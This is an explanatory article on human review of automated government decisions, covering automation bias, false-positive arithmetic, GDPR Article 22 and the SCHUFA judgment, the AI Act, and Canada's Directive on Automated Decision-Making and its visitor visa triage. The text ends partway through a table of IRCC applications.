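# Human Review of Automated Government Decisions and the Protection of Personal Data

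## What human review of automated government decisions is for

Human review of automated government decisions means that an official checks a computer system's output, either before or after it takes effect. Tax offices, benefit agencies, immigration services and child protection departments hold records on millions of people, and many use software to help decide whom to pay, investigate or refuse. Laws and official guidance in many countries call for a person to look at the result. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 such documents (23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents on two disputed kinds of American risk assessment) and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these documents call for. The systems use personal data, and a reviewer often has to look at more of it, so human review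 is as much a matter of data protection as of administrative law.

Advanced analytics uses data matching, statistical models or machine learning on government records to sort, flag or decide cases. It is often simple. Data matching, for example, compares records from two or more databases to find people whose details conflict. A benefit agency might compare the income that claimants declared with the income in other official records and flag every claim where the figures disagree. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives almost the same example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) of a case that an automated welfare system should refer to a person. A mismatch proves little by itself, because the two records may cover different months or one may be out of date.

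A fixed-rule calculation is even simpler and needs no statistics. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of workers' compensation tables, which assign a set sum to each injury and leave no room for individual adjustment. If such a table is put into software, the computer decides the amount.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a case is to involve fraud, harm or some other outcome. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Such a score is harder to review than a mismatch or a table. An official can call an employer about a disputed wage or check the entries that went into a formula, but cannot look up whether a suspect will reoffend.

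According to the EDPS, officers in Durham made the final decision but in practice often followed the tool. The term "automated decision" therefore has to include decisions that a system largely determines as well as those it makes outright. European and British data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions, which are those with no meaningful human involvement. Whether those rules apply depends largely on whether the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result.

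### Before, during and after

In verification, an official checks the facts behind an output against an independent source before the agency acts on it. In the income example, the official asks the employer or the claimant which figure is right, and the payment continues in the meantime.

An official may also decide with the system's output, such as a score or flag, on the screen next to the rest of the file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards review at this stage, while a person can still stop the output from taking effect, as potentially the most consequential form of oversight. It can also be the least effective, because verifying the output requires information that the system did not have. A reviewer who rereads the same wrong income record that produced a flag will probably agree with the flag.

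Reconsideration after a complaint comes last. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the rights that people in the United Kingdom have had since 5 February 2026 when they are subject to significant, solely automated decisions. They have the right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. A complaint can supply facts that no database holds, but it arrives after payments have stopped, and only from people who know there is something to complain about. The EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system has dealt with them.

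A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" might allow any of these, though they protect people to very different degrees. They also affect privacy differently. Verification requires collecting more personal data, sometimes from third parties, about someone who may have done nothing wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends screens that mask sensitive data the reviewer does not strictly need. This is sensible, but designers have to guess in advance what the reviewer will need, and they are most likely to guess wrong in unusual cases.

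### Why anyone wants an official there

Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for having a person check a machine's decisions. Most people would think first of catching mistakes, but several of the reasons have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down or preserving jobs. Five reasons matter most for government decisions.

One purpose of human review is to catch errors. An official can notice that a record is wrong, that a match has joined two different people, or that the model has misjudged the case. Governments adopt these systems for accuracy and consistency, as Green describes, and add the official as quality control.

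**Weighing circumstances that the data lack.** The output may be correct given the system's data but miss a circumstance that matters to the case. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. A benefit agency's equivalent would be hardship that no document records. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, goes further and argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. But the discretion that lets an official bend a rule for one claimant also lets the official refuse another for a bad reason. Green traces a long dispute, with no objective answer in sight, over how much discretion front-line officials should have.

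**Human review is meant to keep legal discretion with the official who holds it.** A statute typically gives a power to a minister, an authority or an officer. The legal scholar Anca-Monica Ardeleanu writes that European administrative law rests on the premise that public officials make the decisions, but finds that premise increasingly hard to sustain (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority*, 2026). An algorithm, however, has no legal standing and cannot hold the authority itself.

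English law requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education minister ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock faulted the minister for not finding out whether the council could make the selection without the teachers' help. Huq argues that this duty covers officials who rely on an AI recommendation, and that they may have to inquire into the reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. The duty would be easy to meet, because courts leave the extent of the inquiry largely to the authority and step in only where no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough.

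**Respect for the person.** Some European writers hold that using a computer to settle something important about a person treats that person as an object, a "data shadow". Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this view from a weaker one. On the strong version, having a human decision-maker is a mark of respect in itself. The weaker version values officials for listening, giving reasons, and letting people tell their own story. It seems easier to defend, since an official who signs a decision without reading it shows the person little respect. In an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman that Crootof and colleagues cite, people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more to them whether somebody had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it. This second finding may be the more awkward one for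 agencies that rely on matching records collected for other purposes.

One purpose of human review is to make someone answerable for the decision. A named official who made the decision can be questioned, disciplined or sued. This works only if the official had the power, information, judgment and time to decide otherwise. If not, Crootof and colleagues warn of what the researcher M.C. Elish named a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest employee absorbs the blame and the people who designed, bought or deployed the system escape it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly criticises UK and EU legal frameworks, arguing that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that holding the reviewer responsible amounts to scapegoating.

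Most research on human review measures whether people spot wrong outputs, so it bears on catching errors and has little bearing on the other four reasons for review. An experiment showing that reviewers miss most false flags would seriously weaken the case for review as quality control, but not the argument that a legislature gave the power to an officer, or that a family facing an investigation should have someone to talk to. Equally, an agency that told the public its reviewers would catch mistakes can't respond to evidence that they don't by appealing to dignity instead.

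### The arithmetic of false positives

A false positive is a person whom a system flags but who does not have the feature it looks for. Even competent reviewers can fail to correct a large number of false positives, mostly for arithmetical reasons, as the following invented example shows.

An agency pays 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are ineligible. Its automated system flags 900 of the ineligible claimants and 4,950 of the 99,000 eligible ones. The system therefore finds nine in ten ineligible claimants and wrongly flags only one in twenty eligible ones. But because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 99 to 1, only about 15% of the flags are correct.

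Now officials review every flag. They clear 80% of the false ones and wrongly clear 5% of the true ones.

| Invented example | Eligible people | Ineligible people | Share who are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Flags from the system | 4,950 | 900 | 85% |
| Adverse decisions after review | 990 | 855 | 54% |

The reviewers prevent 3,960 eligible people from losing their payments, but 990 of the 1,845 remaining adverse decisions, more than half, are still wrong. To reduce that share to one in ten, the reviewers would have to clear about 98% of the false flags.

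The share of wrong decisions depends heavily on how rare ineligibility is. If 10,000 of the claimants were ineligible, the same system and reviewers would leave 900 wrong decisions out of 9,450, a little under 10%. An agency that does not know its true rate of ineligibility cannot work out this share from the quality of its software and staff alone. Reviewing flags also does not catch the 100 ineligible people whom the system missed. The agency could set the system to flag more claimants in order to catch them, but as Crootof and colleagues note, catching more true cases typically means more false positives.

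### Trusting the system too much, or too little

The example simply assumed that reviewers clear 80% of false flags. Psychologists have found two tendencies that would change the figures.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking". Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the official follows a bad output, for instance by stopping a flagged payment even though a payslip in the file shows the flag is wrong. In an omission error, the official misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

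In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with the help of software that issued alerts. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. Both the benefit and the harm came from relying on the software. Automation bias is therefore more than laziness, since it is usually reasonable to follow a system that is usually right.

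Workplace pressures can also discourage officials from overriding a system. The EDPS observes that they may fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. Their reliance on the system may also grow over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes experiments in which using tools that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, which then made people worse at noticing even obvious errors.

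Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a system's output after seeing it err, even when the system is better than the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done. Some first went through 15 practice forecasts, with feedback on their own accuracy, a statistical model's accuracy, or both; the rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies; in this one, its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they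 had seen it outperform them. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, while seeing their own larger mistakes had little effect on their confidence in themselves.

These participants made a single choice to rely on either a model or a person throughout, without a case file or a claimant. An official who reviews flags one at a time may behave differently. Still, algorithm aversion would work against automation bias. In the invented agency, automation bias would lower the 80%, so more eligible people would lose their payments. Algorithm aversion would raise the 5%, so officials would clear more people whom the system had rightly flagged. A remedy for one could worsen the other. For example, the EDPS checklist recommends training staff on known failures of the system. This is an obvious way to counter excessive trust, but Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest it might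 also put some staff off a system that outperforms them.

The two tendencies also make it hard to interpret the most readily available statistic, the override rate, which is the share of system outputs that officials change. In the invented agency it is 68%, because reviewers clear 4,005 of 5,850 flags. If they had cleared 68% of the flags at random, the override rate would be the same, but about 85% of the remaining adverse decisions would be wrong instead of 54%. A very low rate is just as hard to interpret, since it could result from an excellent system or from inattentive reviewers.

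To tell these apart, someone has to know the right answer in at least some cases. The EDPS checklist calls for an error detection rate alongside override frequency, and suggests planting false outputs to see who notices them and having staff decide some cases without the system. It also says that if a system needs constant correction to avoid harm, the institution should deal with the risks before putting it into use. By that standard, the invented agency should not be running its system, because its officials overturn two flags in every three.

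## European data protection law and the right to human intervention

European limits on decisions by computer began as a reaction to data matching. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link different departments' files through a single identity number. The outcry led to a law of January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms. It forbade courts to base any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision. People also gained the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind a computer result used against them.

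Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar test to the whole Union. It covered decisions that significantly affected a person and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Defending the rule in 1992, the European Commission warned that computer output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is a fair description of automation bias, but the rule only partly addresses it. An official who always follows the computer has abdicated responsibility, yet on a literal reading the rule does not cover the official's decisions, because a person signed them. Much of the later argument about the rule comes from this gap.

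The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 is the rule in force in the EU today (Britain has since replaced its own version). Unlike the Directive, Article 22 does not single out processing that evaluates someone's character or conduct. It mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits, only as an example, so a fixed formula that calculates a benefit can also fall under the rule. The GDPR also introduced an express right to human intervention, where the Directive had mentioned only a chance for people to put their point of view.

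### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, point out in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) that an agency can breach the prohibition even if nobody has invoked the right.

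The Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation that comes before the formal decision. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the article. EDPB guidelines from 2018 give refusal of child benefit, housing benefit or entry to a country as examples of legal effects. An effect is similarly significant if, for instance, it lasts a long time or excludes someone from an opportunity. It is less clear whether merely selecting a person for investigation is enough.

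There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Public bodies can seldom use the first two. Benefits are not paid under a contract, and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. Whether tax, benefit and immigration agencies can use an exception therefore depends almost entirely on what the legislature has authorised.

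Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest the decision only where the decision relies on the contract or consent exception. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not list them. The Court of Justice filled most of this gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that the measures include at least those three rights. The separate EU directive on police data had already made human intervention a minimum requirement for decisions authorised by law.

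Countries have used the exception quite differently:

- Germany's administrative procedure act allows a fully automated decision only where a law permits it and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgement. Its tax code lets computers issue assessments, but officials must check a random sample of returns as well as those the risk system picks out.
- France now permits many administrative decisions by algorithm alone, though not decisions on administrative appeals. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled out, as the sole basis for a decision, algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control.
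- The Netherlands has a general permission for automated decisions that public tasks require, but the permission excludes decisions based on profiling.

The German random sample is probably the most useful of these safeguards for finding errors, because it lets officials estimate what the system missed. The Dutch exclusion has had the largest practical consequences. Agencies that profile people to find fraud must either get a specific law authorizing it or show that a person really makes the decision.

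### When a score is itself the decision

In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused a German applicant a loan after the credit-rating company SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision.

The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender generally could not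 have given one.

If a benefit agency buys fraud scores from a company and stops payment whenever the score is high, the Court's reasoning implies that the company may be making the decision when it calculates the score, even though an agency official stops the payment. The company would then need one of the three exceptions and would have to explain its scoring to the people affected. If it only processes data on the agency's instructions, these duties fall on the agency. The same could happen when a tax office passes its risk scores to a municipality. The judgment was about contracts, so applying it to benefits is an inference, but the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on there being a contract.

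The Court did not define "strongly". A natural measure would be the share of bad scores that lead to a bad outcome, but, like the override rate, this figure can be the same whether the system is very good or the reviewers are inattentive. To show that its officials do not simply follow the score, an agency needs evidence of what they looked at, and preferably of what they do when the score is wrong.

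In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised on how Article 22 applies to public bodies that use software to select cases for checking. The tax, benefits and customs services all had such tools. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the advice means that agencies need no specific law if they use the selection only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, and if any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human intervention. In a later letter to the tax administration, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens listed conditions, including that the agency has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and keeps checking for it. The Dutch government noted that the advice also affects agencies outside the finance ministry.

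This is a workable compromise, but it treats selection as fairly harmless. An enquiry can involve months of letters and demands for bank statements, and if the agency suspends payment in the meantime, selection alone causes harm. The compromise also depends on officials properly reviewing the flags. If they uphold nearly every flag without checking it, *SCHUFA* suggests that the software made the decision.

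### The regulators' test of meaningful intervention

The EDPB's guidelines require review to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Court of Justice has gone further for the screening of air passenger data, where it requires an individual human review of every automated match.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has made the most detailed official attempt to explain the general test. In March 2025 it consulted on *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations that design or carry out human reviews. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records responses from government bodies, companies, foundations and academics. The authority announced the finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making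 with AI* (2025). It had earlier fined the tax administration in the childcare benefit scandal, and its letter on risk selection refers the administration to the new guidance, so the guidance seems likely to matter in enforcement.

According to the consultation text, reviewers should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. If they cannot decide what else is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, a misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, but a person would quickly recognise the typing error. An address field may be empty because the person has a protected address, and the software may draw the wrong conclusion.

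Reviewers also need a general idea of how the system reaches its results. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes that they would otherwise have to redo the whole assessment to judge an output. It thinks meaningful review is generally easier to organise for software that follows fixed rules than for machine learning. Evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the original decision, so the consultation text suggests teams in which some people know the subject and others know the software.

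Formal power to intervene is not enough if people cannot use it. In one of the text's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system. Daily quotas and fear of punishment can also keep people from intervening. The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision.

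The way a screen presents a case can also bias the reviewer. A red risk score may suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can anchor their judgement. To keep reviewers alert, the consultation text proposes mixing randomly chosen people into the queue of flagged ones, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in it was flagged. Like the EDPS checklist, the text also suggests planting errors and having reviewers decide some cases without the system.

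As a legal test, the consultation text is demanding about the conditions of review but vague about its results. An agency could train its reviewers, write down their powers and give them half an hour per case, and they could still miss most errors. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do this kind of checking, which is a problem for well-meaning agencies as well as cynical ones. Testing reviewers with planted errors would reveal the problem, but this is only one of dozens of suggestions in the text, which does not specify what share of errors reviewers should catch. The text describes itself as a tool rather than a checklist, which is reasonable given how much cases differ, but this leaves a court with little to measure an agency against.

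### How review fits with the other duties

An agency that satisfies Article 22 still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR, and human review affects most of it.

Personal data must be accurate, and an agency must take reasonable steps to correct errors. If a reviewer clears a false flag but leaves the wrong income figure in the database, the system may flag the same person again next month for the same mismatch. To fix the error fully, the agency has to correct the source record and, under Article 19, tell the other bodies that received the wrong figure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Reviewers therefore need a way to get source records corrected as well as a way to reject the system's output.

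When an agency makes a solely automated decision covered by Article 22, it must give the person affected meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. This special duty may no longer apply once a human reviewer is meaningfully involved, because the decision then falls outside Article 22.

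Adding a good reviewer can reduce a person's rights under data protection law, although national administrative law will usually still require reasons and allow an appeal. Agencies therefore have an incentive to describe their human review as meaningful. A claimant who wants to know how the software worked may first have to show that the official simply approved its output, but the agency holds the best evidence, such as the time spent per case and the override rate.

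Purpose limitation means an agency may not collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. A benefit reviewer can't browse tax records just because they would be informative; a law has to permit that use. Review also creates new data, such as notes on why an official rejected a flag. These notes could help improve the model or assess staff, but the agency has to justify each of those further uses.

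Each extra reviewer could look up a neighbour or leak a file, so security requires limits on access and a log of who opened which files. The log can show whether a reviewer opened a payslip before upholding a flag, although staff who know about it can open documents without reading them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly.

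Unlike the GDPR's transparency rules on automated decisions, its duty to carry out an impact assessment does not apply only to solely automated decisions. Article 35 requires an assessment for systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is "based on" automated processing and leads to significant decisions, so an agency cannot escape the duty by adding an official. In its 2024 advice, the Dutch authority treats compliance with Article 22 as an integral part of the assessment. In its consultation text, it adds that agencies should test the system together with its reviewers before launch and record the results in the assessment, including how long reviewers needed and what knowledge they lacked. Agencies that did this would have much better evidence about human review than most now have.

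### When the reviewer needs to know more

Human review conflicts most sharply with data minimisation, the principle that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". To verify a flag, a reviewer needs extra facts, which are often more private than those that caused it.

In a hypothetical case, a benefit agency's software flags a woman because her address is missing and her declared income is lower than in an official wage record. Her address is protected because a former partner has threatened her, and her pay fell while she was off sick. An official who knew this would quickly clear the flag. But the first fact could put her in danger if it leaked, and the second is health data, a special category that Article 9 of the GDPR forbids agencies to process unless an exception applies.

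Data minimisation and the duty to consider all relevant data conflict less than they appear to. Minimisation requires data to be adequate as well as limited, and if the purpose is a correct decision, a file that cannot reveal an obvious mistake is inadequate. An agency therefore cannot use minimisation to justify showing its reviewers only a score. The duty to consider all relevant data does not entitle a reviewer to read a person's whole medical file in case it contains something useful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that an agency may limit a reviewer's freedom to add information, particularly special categories of data.

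In most cases, asking a narrower question solves the problem. The agency can work out what the reviewer needs to know and look for the answer that reveals the least personal data, as in this example.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Least revealing answer | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a good reason for the missing address? | The population register confirms that the address is protected, without giving it | The reviewer |
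| Do the two income figures cover the same months? | The dates of the pay periods | The reviewer |
| Is the lower income figure right? | A payslip for the disputed months, with any reason for absence blacked out | The reviewer |
| Does illness affect her entitlement? | A medical statement, if the benefit rules make illness relevant | A specialist, who tells the reviewer only the conclusion |

Agencies can apply the same idea to screens by hiding sensitive fields until the reviewer records a reason for opening them. This is more flexible than masking the fields permanently, and it documents why the reviewer looked.

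These arrangements have drawbacks. A simple yes from the population register may be wrong if the register is wrong, and the reviewer cannot check it. Every request takes time, and an official with a quota may uphold the flag rather than fill in another form. Asking the woman herself respects her control over her data, but a letter from a fraud department can be frightening, and the Dutch authority points out that a request for more information can weigh heavily on a person. A call to her employer is worse for her privacy, because it reveals that the benefit office is looking into her.

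In the hypothetical agency with 100,000 claimants, thorough verification would mean examining the private affairs of all 4,950 people whom the system wrongly flagged. Narrow questions would make each check less intrusive, but a system that flagged fewer of these people would protect their privacy most. An agency should count this intrusion before it adopts the system, ideally in the impact assessment.

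More data does not always improve review. The consultation text warns that too much information can overwhelm a reviewer and that a number without context means little. Two payslips for the relevant months may be more useful than forty screens of history, and they also protect privacy better.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of the cases in which such decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

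The list would be exhaustive, so logically the two versions forbid much the same things. But lawyers read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may read a list of permissions more generously. This was the main objection of the EDPB and EDPS in February 2026. They proposed wording under which a significant decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies, and they wanted the text to confirm that individuals can still invoke the rule as a right. They accepted that the mere possibility of a human decision should not rule out automation under a contract, but they wanted this explanation moved from the article to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text. They also wanted the recital to say that automation is necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive method exists, whether automated or not.

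The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, retreated from the Commission's approach. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomed an early draft that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. By 21 May, however, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) included a revised version of the article, which rearranges the paragraphs but restores the words "right not to be subject". Its recital still allows automation where a person could have made the decision, and tells organisations to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The data protection authorities had wanted organisations to compare automation with human decision-making, but the recital does not ask for this.

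The Council of the EU's note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to the article or the recital. The Council announced its negotiating mandate on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary of the mandate, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The June position is therefore the best available guide to what governments want for that article. When the Council agreed its mandate, the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, which it must do before the three institutions can negotiate. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

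The dispute over contracts matters less to public bodies than to lenders and insurers, because public bodies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Neither the Commission nor the Council's May draft changes that exception much. A benefit claimant would gain more from a rule that made the three safeguards explicit for decisions authorised by law. The May draft, like the present article, spells them out only for decisions based on contract or consent.

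### Human oversight under the AI Act

While the GDPR restricts decisions that lack meaningful human involvement, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and many systems used in policing, migration and asylum.

Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that develop these systems. Developers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The system must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Act normally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police,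 migration and border work where it would be disproportionate. For other systems, the Act requires the means of oversight but sets no standard for how many errors overseers must catch.

Article 26 requires an agency that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Article 86 gives a person significantly harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, even if an official took a real part in them, unless other EU law already provides it. Adding a good reviewer may therefore let an agency avoid giving this explanation under the GDPR, but not under Article 86.

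The EU AI Act covers fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a comparison of two income records or a compensation table turned into code will usually fall outside the Act, though Article 22 can apply to both. The Act's coverage of tax is also partly limited, because under its recitals, systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

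The oversight duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include benefit and migration tools. EU governments and Parliament's negotiators then agreed changes through a separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council confirmed on 13 May, as reported in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have longer for systems already in use, since the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

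## Canadian and United States rules: who may refuse and what must be verified

European law bases most of its protections on how much a person took part in a decision. Canada's federal government instead grades each system by its likely impact, and its immigration department lets software find in an applicant's favour but requires an officer to make every refusal. Since 1988, the United States has had a rule that focuses more on checking facts than on who decides. It requires an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching records to verify it before cutting anyone's benefits.

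### Canada's Directive and its four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments. Its Directive is an instruction to officials, not a statute, so it gives applicants no right like the one in Article 22.

The Directive is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it still covers a system when an official is added to the process. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists covered uses such as fraud estimates, matched data shown to an officer, and sorting applications by criteria that a machine has defined. It also counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, which European law leaves unclear.

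The Directive has large gaps, though. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's main tax authority, because of the agency's founding statute. It exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department changes them significantly. It also exempts software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, which would probably include a compensation table turned into code.

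Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The table shows the current score band for each level and the human involvement that the 2023 text of the Directive required.

| Level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None required in individual decisions |
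| II | Moderate | 26–50% | None required in individual decisions |
| III | High | 51–75% | Set points for intervention; a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Set points for intervention; a person makes the final decision |

The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada's draft of those changes, kept the dividing line between Levels II and III but made the duties more specific. At Levels I and II, staff would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints, and use them to find and correct problems. These records would give Canada some of the data it needs to judge its reviewers, although an override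 log has the same weaknesses as any override rate if the right answers are not known.

The score on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines whether a person must make the final decision. The tool's 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these points and questions about impact for up to 52, while the type of decision can add only eight. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of these mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

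A system that scores 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the system's score to about 81, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. The department can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by scoring well on consultation, documentation and other safeguards that do not necessarily make individual decisions more accurate.

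Departments also score themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not knowing the answer. Publication and outside review provide some check. The 2023 text required a department to consult at least one qualified expert at Level II and at least two at Level IV.

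### How the visitor visa system sorts people

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using advanced analytics on online visitor visa applications from China in 2018 and soon added India. In January 2022, it updated the models for both countries and introduced a third for the rest of the world, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

The process starts with rules that experienced officers wrote to pick out complex cases. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration firm that submitted a brief to Parliament, says the department removes these cases before a model sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity. Someone Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years may well count as a simple case.

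The system can find an applicant eligible if the application is simple enough. Eligibility includes whether the person is likely to leave Canada at the end of the visit. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal history, and makes the final decision. The officer can reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it. For all other applicants, an officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility.

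IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the department assessed simple files for eligibility 87% faster with the system. This figure covers only the eligibility step, not an applicant's whole wait.

Other Canadian immigration tools go further. The examples below come from IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

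| Application | What the system may do alone | What remains for an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from abroad | Find a routine applicant eligible | Admissibility and the final decision |
| Private sponsorship of a refugee | Approve a routine sponsor | The refugee's eligibility and admissibility, and the final decision |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary scheme) | Approve some applications completely | Applications the system does not approve |
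| Electronic travel authorization | Approve some applications completely | Applications the system does not approve |

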